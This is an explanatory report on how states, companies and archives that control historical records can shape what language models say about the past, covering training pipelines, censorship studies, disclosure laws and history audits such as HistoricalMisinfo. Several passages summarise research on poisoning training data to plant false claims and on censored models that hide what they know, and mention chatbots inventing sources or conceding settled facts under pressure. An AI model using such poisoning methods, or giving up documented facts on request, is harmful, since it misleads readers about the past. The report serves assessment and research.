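# Control over historical records and what AI systems believe happened

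## How control of records could shape a model's account of the past

A language model is a computer program that produces text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing text, its *corpus*. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on language models, and people use them to find out what happened in the past, such as who gave an order, how many people died or why an army lost. The answers derive from news reports, encyclopedia entries, memoirs, official statements and forum posts. Nearly all of that text has an owner or a host, who can usually change it. A *record holder* is anyone who can add to, alter, delete, rank or restrict a body of records, whether a state, a company, a platform owner or an archive. Control over records therefore gives some control over models' answers about the past, but it is hard to tell how much, because a document goes through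 a long process that loses information before it affects an answer.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose a newspaper reported that soldiers fired on a crowd in a certain town on a certain day. Most developers disclose little about how such a report would get into their models. The Allen Institute for AI, however, published the data and code behind its model Olmo 3, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process.

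The report must first appear in a crawl, a mass copying of web pages by an automated program. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. The Olmo 3 team took 104 of its collections, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. They removed pages from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion. For the shooting, the language filter may matter more than all the others. If the town's newspapers publish in another language, this filter removes their reports, and the model learns from whatever foreign correspondents, exiles and the English service of the government's press agency wrote.

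Next the team removed duplicates, which brought the total down to 9.7 billion. They kept one copy of each set of identical documents, so a wire story on five hundred sites counts once. When documents were nearly identical, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but it means that if the newspaper's owner later rewrites one sentence of the report, the new version can replace the original in the corpus.

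Software then sorted the surviving pages by topic and graded them for quality. It had been trained to favour text that resembles helpful explanations and chatbot answers. The team trained many small models to find the mixture of topics that gave the best test scores, and that mixture gave extra weight to science and software. The highest-graded pages could appear up to seven times, and the lowest-graded were left out. This left 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original number. None of these steps checked whether a page's claims were true, including claims about whether soldiers fired on anyone.

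*Pretraining* comes next. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the corpus. The newspaper report slightly changes the model's internal numbers, as does everything else on the subject, and the model usually keeps no label showing which newspaper a claim came from. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that, when documents conflict, a model is influenced by how often each claim appears and whether its source looks trustworthy. Counting documents can still mislead an assessor. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, in a copy from March 2023, supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens (the word fragments that models process), but question-and-answer text made from wiki articles supplied 3% of the tokens in a shorter second stage.

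In *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model answers with example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards. The developer can use them to make the model clearer or more polite, or to teach it to decline any question about the shooting.

*Retrieval* bypasses nearly all of this. The chatbot looks up documents when it answers, and the model writes from what the search finds. An owner who edits a page in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Waddington (2026) asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938, and received a link to a supposedly scholarly resource. The link led to a neo-Nazi edition on the Internet Archive, a public digital library, with a preface honouring the book's publisher as a martyr.

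### What it means for a model to believe something

A chatbot may tell one user that the soldiers fired and another, an hour later, that they did not, so it would be premature to call either statement a belief. The term *model belief*, which implies nothing about consciousness, is best reserved for a claim that a model asserts and reasons from consistently across wordings and contexts.

Slocum and colleagues turn this idea into three tests of whether a model deeply holds a claim. The claim should affect tasks that depend on it only indirectly, survive argument, and look like a known truth in measurements of the model's internal activity. For example, a model that falsely believes cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F will write the wrong temperature into software for an oven, even if nobody has mentioned the claim. The team used several methods to try to teach 24 false claims to Llama 3.3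 70B, an open model from Meta. Claims in the prompt affected the model's work, but the model abandoned them when challenged. It often kept claims it had learned from training documents, even when a second model argued against them. The exceptions were claims that clash with basic knowledge. A model that had learned a wrong law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

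For historical records, this tentatively suggests that text in the training corpus can affect a model's beliefs more deeply than text it retrieves, and that a model's account of an obscure killing is easier to change than its account of a world war. But the experimenters used a concentrated set of documents about one claim, late in the model's training, which are more favorable conditions than any record holder has.

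Whether "belief" is a useful word depends partly on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions on each of 500 cases, none of them historical, in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For the most capable models, the researchers could use some of the answers to infer a single number, representing a degree of belief, that predicted the other answers well. This worked much less reliably for weaker models.

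What a model says in a long argument is poor evidence of what it believes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that sustained pressure, with no new evidence, led some models to withdraw or suspend their endorsement of settled facts, including the Moon landings, though some newer models resisted longer. So a screenshot of a chatbot conceding that an atrocity never happened is weak evidence about its training data.

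### Three kinds of contested event

A *contested event* is a past event whose facts or meaning people publicly dispute. What makes a good answer depends on what they dispute.

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot's *Silencing the Past* (1995) is a study of how history gets made, and of the Haitian Revolution in particular. Trouillot notes that historians do not know how many labourers died building Sans Souci, the palace of Haiti's King Henry Christophe. A model asked for the number should say that it is unknown rather than give a confident figure, whichever side the figure favours.

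Other facts are settled, but an interested party denies them. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Chinese-developed model's answer to a question about the Chinese democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, which was that no official information in China indicated any such thing. A good answer states the fact, because giving the denial equal weight gives the denier most of what they wanted.

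Some disputes are over interpretation. Trouillot observes that historians agree on most events of Haiti's war of independence, but that Haitians usually stress their ancestors' courage, while foreigners, especially white ones, stress the yellow fever that weakened the French. A good answer describes both emphases and who holds them.

The boundaries between settled fact, uncertainty and viewpoint are not firm. Interested parties like to present a settled fact as uncertain or as a matter of viewpoint, so an assessor has to classify the event before scoring any answer. Room for interpretation also does not make every account equally valid. In one of Trouillot's examples, someone who invents archival documents about a massacre and publishes the result as history has produced a fake, not a fiction. A *revisionist account* is a version that distorts, omits or reframes documented facts. It does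 not require invented evidence, and omission alone is often enough to produce one.

### What a record holder can do, and what a developer can do

A record holder can add text. For example, a state with a large press can publish its version of the shooting every day, in several languages and free to read. A *Nature* study of state media examines this power. Adding text should work best in a *data void*, a subject on which little reliable text exists, because the new text has less to compete with.

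Altering a record replaces its text instead of adding other text to compete with it. In a process like Olmo 3's, a light edit could do more than a deletion to keep the original text out of the training data. The Olmo 3 team drew on 104 collections, so a page that its owner deleted in 2024 could still come in from an earlier collection. If the owner lightly edited the page instead, the new version could replace the earlier copies. Neither change affects a model that has already finished training, unless the model uses retrieval.

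Deletion probably affects a model's account of the past most when it is quick and continues for years. A crawler may never collect a post that a censor removes within hours. Pan and Xu write that, because of decades of censorship, Chinese-language corpora largely lack certain information, such as content about protests and other collective action.

A holder can also restrict access to records without destroying them. When the Olmo 3 team collected academic papers, they did not bypass paywalls, and they obeyed robots.txt files, in which site owners state what crawlers may copy. In a small test described in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand, a historian of Japan, asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl's wartime diary contained about Saipan, the scene of a battle in 1944. The diary exists in a privately printed edition and is not online. DeepSeek answered that it knew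 of no such record, but Gemini and ChatGPT invented the contents. Gemini described the diarist, who was in the Japanese countryside at the time, as a typist on Saipan, and attributed to her a line from a soldier's diary that circulates widely on the web. Nobody had hidden this diary for political reasons, but if a holder did hide one, a chatbot might likewise repeat the most common story instead of saying that it has no record.

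A developer can shape its own model's account of the past without any of these powers, because post-training acts on the model directly, quickly and on chosen topics. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the models from elsewhere less than 3%. The language of the question also made a difference, but a much smaller one than where the model was developed. This suggests that Chinese-language records were not the main cause, since the language of the question should have mattered a great deal if they had been. The study is observational, and comparing refusals may overstate the developer's influence, because post-training produces refusals most readily, while a gap in the training data is more likely to produce a wrong answer. One Chinese model described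 Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Either post-training or a gap in the training data could have caused this error.

A model's country of origin is a coarse guide to how it handles political requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports no distinctive pattern of political refusal among Chinese-developed models as a group, although the chance of refusal for the same political activity depended on whether the request concerned China. Refusal also does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests sometimes answer correctly, so post-training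 can suppress what a model learned from the records without erasing it.

A developer has strong control over its own model. A record holder's influence is weaker, slower and less certain, but it reaches every model trained on those records, including models from foreign companies that would never take its orders. A government can have both kinds of influence. China's 2023 rules require developers to keep prohibited political content out of their models, and the Chinese government also censors the web that Chinese-language training corpora draw on.

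### Silences before AI, and after

Scholars worried about control of archives long before anyone trained a language model. Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four moments: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the moment of "retrospective significance", when people settle what the past amounts to. (Trouillot also calls the making of narratives "fact retrieval", which has nothing to do with a chatbot's search.)

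The example is Colonel Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, who shared his name with the palace. An African-born former slave, he fought the French so effectively in 1802 that they had to change tactics. Christophe's soldiers later killed him. The papers that the French commander Rochambeau preserved contain more than fifty entries on Fressinet, a minor French general, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. A program that learned about the war from how often those papers mention each man would get it badly wrong, even if every sentence in them were true.

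Silences take different forms at other moments. Planters in the Caribbean often left newborn slaves out of their registers until the child seemed likely to live, so no source existed for many of them. Archivists choose whose papers to keep and which themes to file them under. Details of the colonel's rank and career had been in print since the late eighteenth century, but historians rarely used them. Trouillot illustrates the question of significance with Disney's America, a planned theme park. Its history could have been as accurate as an average textbook's, but that would not have settled what visitors ought to make of it.

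Separating these moments is useful because different silences need different remedies. Scanning more registers will not recover infants whom nobody registered, whereas the colonel's story could be told from existing documents once someone chose to write it. Roughly similar moments occur when information about the past reaches a model. Someone does or does not write a report of the shooting, crawlers and filters assemble an archive, the model composes a narrative, and post-training and the reader's questions help determine what counts as important.

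Historians have recently compared training data to archives. "Training data is an archive," writes Waddington, and it reflects decisions about what to record, what to digitise and which institutions to trust. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models about good forest management, choosing the subject because it is uncontroversial. All four left out Indigenous practice, which has an extensive scholarly literature, but supplied it once challenged, so the material was available and had gone unused. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) likewise treats a model as a condensed version of its corpora that reflects decisions about what to include. In Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), co-author Farr recounts putting an archivist's questions to the makers of talkie, a "vintage" model, asking what they would include or exclude and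 how they would acknowledge the gaps.

A reader of Rochambeau's papers knows that a French general kept them and can discount them accordingly. A chatbot can give much the same account to millions of people without showing whose papers it came from, and that combination of a missing source and a large audience is new. Even accurate accounts have some effect on readers' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests of 1968, either from Wikipedia or in factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Compared with Wikipedia, the model's default summaries moved readers' opinions about 0.1 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. The shift was small and the study covered only two events, but it happened without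 an editor having to argue for it, and readers had no reason to notice it.

Researchers do not yet know how much each kind of control over records can change models' accounts of the past, which models it affects, or how long the effect lasts. Audits can measure models' current answers to historical questions, and poisoning experiments, in which researchers place altered text in training data, can estimate how much text is needed to change those answers. But a state press, a platform under a new owner and a closed archive affect different stages of the path from record to model, and models have different training cutoffs, so there is little reason to expect one estimate to apply to every case.

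## Finding out which records a model learned from and who holds them

To judge how far a record holder can steer a model's account of an event, an assessor first needs a list of the records about the event that the model probably learned from, with the holder of each. The assessor can make this list for a few models by searching the training corpus, but only the developer can search the corpus of most commercial models. Everyone else has to infer the list from contracts, legal disclosures and the model's own answers.

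### What an open corpus contains

Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, is a good place to start because anyone can download and search it. Its composition depends a good deal on what is counted. The shares below are calculated from the totals that Ettinger and colleagues report. The pool is everything left after cleaning and removing duplicates, and the training mix is the part used in pretraining.

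| Source | Documents in the pool | Documents in the training mix | Tokens in the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97.0% | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 1.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.7% | 13.6% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Research preprints | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The mathematical pages also came from Common Crawl, so the crawl supplied nearly 79% of the tokens. The team left about a third of the pool's encyclopedia text out of the mix. An assessor therefore cannot assume that Olmo 3 was trained on the Wikipedia article about a given massacre, although the crawl may have supplied copies from other sites.

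News, forums, and books other than Wikibooks (a collection of free textbooks) have no rows of their own. A newspaper's report of a massacre is included in the Common Crawl row as an ordinary web page, so the assessor has to look at the web addresses of individual documents to find out who published it.

Forum content is more visible in the shorter second stage of Olmo 3's training. Question-and-answer text that software generated from Reddit posts made up 5.9% of the tokens in that stage but about 43% of the documents, because the items were short. An inventory could accurately report either figure as Reddit's share, so it should state whether it counts tokens or documents.

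Books and old newspapers can matter much more in smaller languages, where the web offers less text. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose developers obtained old newspapers, books and journals from the national library, mostly as scans. This was the largest of the three PDF collections they converted to text. Some scans already had machine-read text, but it was so poor that the developers repeated the conversion. The library could greatly influence what such a model learns about events before the web, through which years it hands over and how legible the scans are.

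### Topic share

A holder's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its power over one event. Most of what a model learns about a massacre comes from documents that mention it, and a publisher's millions of recipes and football results do little to change that. The more useful measure is *topic share*, the fraction of a corpus's documents on one subject that come from one record holder:

topic share = the holder's documents on the subject ÷ all documents on the subject

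In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, a publishing group holds ten million, or 1%. A search finds 500 documents on one massacre, and 200 of them are on the group's sites, so its topic share is 40%. A video-game forum holds 100 million documents, or 10% of the corpus, but only five of them mention the massacre, so its topic share is 1%. The forum is ten times as large as the group but matters far less for this topic. The group's 200 documents make up 0.00002% of the corpus, so no summary of the corpus's overall composition would reveal them.

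The result depends on how the assessor defines the subject. Suppose the dispute is about who gave the order, and only 60 of the 500 documents discuss that. If 54 of those are the group's, its share is 90%. For the war as a whole, the group might have 600 documents out of 20,000, or 3%. All three figures are correct. The 90% bears most directly on the dispute, but a handful of misclassified documents would change it noticeably. An assessor should fix the definitions before counting, because it is easy to choose afterwards whichever one gives the most alarming number.

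If a government calls the massacre "the disturbances", a search for "massacre" will miss much of the government's text and understate its share. Searching for places, dates and personal names in every relevant language helps, as does then reading a sample of documents by hand to see what the search missed.

The assessor must then work out who owns each web address. If three local news sites with 90 further documents on the massacre turn out to belong to the same publishing group, its share rises from 40% to 58%. Company registers, shared staff and identical page templates sometimes reveal common ownership, which the address itself rarely does. One operation can have many addresses, as with the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites, whose pages auditors have looked for in Common Crawl. A hundred newspapers may also reprint one news agency's report, and each can delete its own copy even though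 the agency wrote it. A blogging platform can delete thousands of posts about the massacre that its users wrote. The inventory should therefore list each holder and what it can do to a record.

Topic share measures how much of a holder's text a model was trained on, not how that text affected the model's beliefs. It also depends on when one counts the documents. Suppose the developer's quality filter favours the publishing group's 200 documents about the massacre and repeats each three times, while the other 300 appear once. The group's share then rises from 40% to 67%. If instead 150 of the group's documents are near-copies of ten reports, removing duplicates leaves it with 60 documents out of 360, or 17%. It is therefore better to count documents in the final training mix than in the raw crawl. The number of documents matters too, because 40% of five documents is a much weaker basis for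 any conclusion than 40% of 5,000. If the group rewrites all its reports, its topic share may not change, so the assessor also has to compare versions of the text. Researchers have measured similar shares for Chinese state-coordinated text, which is possible only where the corpus is open.

### Contracts and licences

Published licensing deals are often the first clue to which records a closed model learned from. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, cited the company's contract with the Associated Press to California legislators. Such a contract establishes that the developer has some lawful access to a news agency's material, but not that a particular model trained on it. OpenAI explains in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its partnerships may include rights to display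 a partner's content to users, access to non-public material such as archives and metadata, or both. Display rights affect retrieval, and a news agency's reports that appear only there would not affect what the model learned in training.

The lack of a licence is also weak evidence that a model didn't learn from a newspaper, since the paper's free pages may have reached the model through Common Crawl. Some developers hold records themselves. OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, depending on their settings, and X's terms allow training on users' posts.

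### The European Union's training summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the rules. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

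The most useful item in the template for someone assessing historical records is a list of the web domains from which the developer's own crawler collected the most text. The developer should list the top 10% of domains by size of content, or fewer if it is a small company. For a crawl of several million domains, that would be a long and informative list. But the list leaves out Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset, and it favours large sites, so a small local site with the only published testimony about a killing might not appear.

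Other rules also leave out information that an assessor would want:

- Developers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used in the same medium, such as text. A national archive's open collection could fall below that line and still contain most of what the model read about the country's civil war.
- For commercially licensed data, they need only state that they have licences and for which media. They do not have to name the licensor.
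- They need to list other private datasets only if these are publicly known.
- They do not have to give the exact mix of sources. For the amount of text they choose one of three size bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, observes that these bands often group very different models together.
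- Documents that a model retrieves while answering fall outside the mandatory part, unless the model also learns from them.

Many developers publish less than the template calls for. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names one public text dataset, Common Crawl. The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, including research repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals". A region-specific portal could be an independent newspaper or a ministry of information. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also gives categories, such as legal and government resources, instead of domain names. OpenAI's summary lists earlier OpenAI models among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's training text, so some of what GPT-6 Astra learned about the past may have come from records that only those earlier models were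 trained on.

The Commission's wording gives developers some excuse. Its notice refers to a list of domains "in a summarised narrative form", while the template calls for actual names, in the form "example.com". Soon after the template was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was also unclear whether the 10% applied to each medium separately or to all media together.

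The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has tried to find and grade the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no developer had stated which specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its dated collections they used, so nobody could check whether a particular page was in them. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, an A and an A+, which suggests that the poor grades reflect developers' choices more than any limit in the template.

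Enforcement is at an early stage. AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, writes that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summaries. The Office has also sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Even strict enforcement would not establish whether a given record was in a model's corpus, because the Commission has ruled out checking individual works. It does recommend that developers voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. An assessor could ask a partner newspaper or archive to make such a request, though a developer is free to refuse.

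### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). One topic is the sources or owners of the datasets, which could be very useful for an inventory. The developer must also state when it collected the data and whether it bought or licensed any of it. The law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

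The first disclosures do little to identify record holders. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers in a few paragraphs to public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, without naming a dataset or an owner. It gives about 2018 as the date OpenAI began collecting data, while the company's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the period of its crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The two start dates may refer to different things, but neither document explains the difference, and an assessor cannot rely on either to determine whether the model saw the original or the edited version of a 2014 article. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found OpenAI's and Anthropic's early filings similarly broad.

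xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, that they help people judge where a system's biases come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026, and the company appealed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. As of 28 November it had not published a decision, Popular AI reports, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

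The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a win for California would not by itself produce more detailed disclosures. Nobody has settled how specific the statute's "high-level summary" must be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the statute as modest on its face. If a court reads it that way, California may defeat the challenge and still be unable to demand the names of record holders. xAI's voluntary disclosures do not fill the gap. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the company scored zero on naming its five largest public datasets.

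### Testing the model itself

When documents don't show whether a model learned from a record, an assessor can test whether the model has memorised it. The assessor turns off web search, gives the model the opening of a passage, and checks whether it continues word for word. The passage should be long and hard to guess, because a model can complete something formulaic, such as an official expression of condolence, without having read that particular one. The assessor also needs to try passages in a similar style that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished documents, to find out how often it succeeds by chance.

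A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on some copy of the text, but it does not identify which copy. A general's communiqué may appear on a ministry's website, in two hundred newspapers and in a history book, and the continuation would look the same whichever one the model learned from. Differences between versions can narrow the possibilities. If the ministry later removed a sentence about civilian deaths and the model completes the passage without it, the model probably learned the edited version, though perhaps from a newspaper that reprinted it.

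A failed test is much weaker evidence, because a model may have learned from a survivor's testimony even if it does not recite it. Models can learn what a document claims without memorising its wording, and developers reduce memorisation when they remove duplicates from the training data. Post-training may also teach a model to decline to reproduce long texts.

Membership inference tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. Those probabilities should be higher for text the model was trained on, but other factors can also affect them, especially the text's age. If the known training documents date from 2020 and the comparison documents from 2026, a test may be detecting the difference in date rather than membership. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark that tries to control for such confounders. It uses OLMo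 2, an earlier Allen Institute model whose training data is public, so researchers can check whether a test's results are correct. A result for one model may not apply to another in the same family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was trained on one pass through its pretraining corpus, while the 32-billion-parameter version was trained on one and a half passes, so it processed many documents twice. Most tests of this kind cannot be used on many commercial services, because those services do not reveal word probabilities.

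OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, lets a user select an answer from one of the institute's models, then searches the training data for text that matches parts of the answer word for word. It keeps the longer and more distinctive matches and displays the documents that contain them. If an answer about a massacre shares an unusual phrase with a state news agency's report, the assessor has found a source worth examining.

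An OLMoTrace match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. A hundred other documents may contain the same claim in different words or in translation, and OLMoTrace would miss them all. A claim may also survive rewriting that removes the wording needed to identify its source. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite texts containing planted claims, and about two-thirds of the claims survived. OLMoTrace also needs an open corpus, so it cannot trace an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini.

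### From the crawl to the corpus

Many developers use Common Crawl, but finding a page there establishes only that a developer could have used it. Pages are often discarded before training. Graf and colleagues simulated what happens to text in the comment sections of pages from a 2025 crawl. About 28% of the comments disappeared when software converted the pages to plain text. Of the pages that remained, 29% passed the filters for length, repetition and similar faults. Of those, 40% passed the English-language filters, and 47% of those then passed the quality filter, so only about 5.5% passed all three stages. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% passed. A newspaper's article pages may well do better than pages with comments, and a developer that keeps other languages will discard far fewer pages.

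For a closed model, the best estimate of topic share usually comes from an open corpus built from the same crawl. The assessor counts the documents on the massacre in the open corpus, groups them by owner, and adjusts for anything known about the closed model, such as a licence with a news agency. The estimate is more reliable when the two corpora are more alike. Dolma 3's web text is in English, so it is a reasonable substitute for the English-language part of another developer's corpus, but a poor one for the full corpus of a model also trained on local press in Amharic or Burmese. It also doesn't reflect what holders have added, rewritten or deleted since the end of 2024.

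## Measuring what a model says happened

An inventory of records shows roughly what a model learned from, but not how it answers questions about a massacre. To test that, an assessor runs an audit, which puts a planned set of questions to the model and scores the answers against accounts of the events written in advance. A handful of questions is not enough, because chatbots pick their words partly at random and a small change in a question can change the facts in the answer. An audit also provides a baseline. If a publisher rewrites its archive next year, the assessor can put the same questions to the next model and compare the answers.

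### Designing an audit

How to choose events depends on the purpose. Casademunt and colleagues wanted false answers to study, so they generated 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese developers censor and kept the 100 that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered least accurately. The share of false answers in such a set doesn't measure how often the model gets Chinese history wrong. An assessor who wants to measure that rate should choose events without looking at the model's answers. It also helps to include some events that nobody has a motive to distort. If a model is as unreliable about a train crash as about a massacre in the same country and decade, thin records are a more likely cause than propaganda.

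The assessor then writes two accounts of each event. The documented account lists the facts an adequate answer must include, such as that soldiers fired on a crowd, a named general gave the order, and about 200 people died. The revisionist account should be one that somebody actually promotes, such as a ministry's statement that 12 rioters died in clashes. Having both makes omissions easier to spot. The answer "Lives were lost during the disturbances" contains nothing false, so a fact-checker might pass it, but it is much closer to the ministry's account.

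The prompts should resemble what people ask for, including speeches and school essays as well as plain questions. The assessor runs each prompt several times, each in a new conversation, and scores the answers by rules fixed before anyone has read them.

### HistoricalMisinfo

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) describes a large audit of this kind. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, pairs a factual and a revisionist account of each of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. One is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, in which a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. In the revisionist account, it was a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies. Coverage is uneven. China has 100 events, Russia and the Soviet Union 76, Germany 75, Japan and Guinea 50 each, North Korea 40 and the Philippines 30. The other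 38 countries and regions have 79 between them. More than half of the events date from 1945 to 1990.

The team had Google's Gemma 3 model turn each event into 11 kinds of request: a plain question, a textbook chapter, a structured data record, a newspaper article, a correction to a faulty article, a social media post, a commemorative speech, arguments for and against a claim, a museum label, a policy brief and a fact check. That made 5,500 neutral prompts. Another set used the same formats but pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations.

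Five models answered the prompts. Three language models then each compared every answer with both accounts and judged whether it was closer to the factual one. A majority vote determined whether the answer failed.

| Model | Failed, neutral prompts | Lowest and highest judge, neutral prompts | Failed, revisionist prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 7.9%–18.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 8.3%–28.2% | 80.7% |
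| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 11.2%–25.6% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 18.5%–33.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 28.5%–39.1% | 96.9% |

Under neutral prompts, outright endorsement of the revisionist account made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of failures, depending on the model. In most failures, the model softened or omitted the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. An assessor who checked answers only for false statements would therefore miss most failures.

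Failure rates depended heavily on the format. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches failed most often, and fact checks, data records and textbook chapters least often. An audit that used only fact checks would underestimate how often a pupil who asks for a speech gets one that fails.

Some of the differences between countries are probably noise. Iran had the highest failure rate, 53%, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event. Guinea's rate of 38%, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union, is less likely to be noise because it is based on 50 events. Ortu and colleagues suggest that limited documentation in English may leave models more susceptible to alternative accounts, as one would expect in a data void.

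The failure rates of 81% to 97% under revisionist prompts mostly measure how readily models follow instructions. A model that writes a propaganda speech on request may still answer a plain question correctly, and these models usually passed when the prompts were neutral. The high rates are relevant to concerns about mass-produced propaganda, but the neutral prompts are more useful for judging a record holder's influence.

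Ortu and colleagues caution that an automated score measures which of two written accounts an answer is closer to, and does not establish that the answer is revisionist. No professional historians took part, most of the sources were English-language or Western, and the judges may have reacted to wording more than meaning. The team does not consider automated judging a full substitute for expert assessment.

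Some failures are unrelated to revisionism. In the team's example, the prompt is for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957 and doesn't name Kyshtym. The model invents a dam breach that killed hundreds, a claim no Soviet official ever made.

The scoring rules also affect the results. The prompts for debate arguments call for balance, but judges must fail any answer that doesn't support the factual side, which probably explains part of the high failure rate for debates. Judges must also accept casualty figures that are too high and penalise only those that are too low, which would be a serious gap in an audit of a government that exaggerates what its enemies did. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots.

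### Who writes the accounts and who scores the answers

An assessor working alone can write documented accounts of hundreds of events, but will make mistakes about unfamiliar countries. One HistoricalMisinfo entry is titled Guinea's 1960 "Cultural Revolution", but its factual account gives 1968 as the start of the revolution. A historian of Guinea would probably have caught this. If other Guinean entries have similar errors, those errors could account for some of the country's high failure rate.

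A model can write the accounts even more cheaply. Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers, and checked them with a second model, which left more than 1,500 facts. But the standard omits any fact that GPT-4.1-mini cannot supply. If a record holder removed something from the records that every developer uses, this method would not detect the removal.

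When an audit has serious consequences, it is worth paying at least two historians who disagree about the event's meaning to list the facts they both accept. This means the audit can cover fewer events. Where the historians cannot agree on a fact, the assessor can score whether the model's answer acknowledges the uncertainty.

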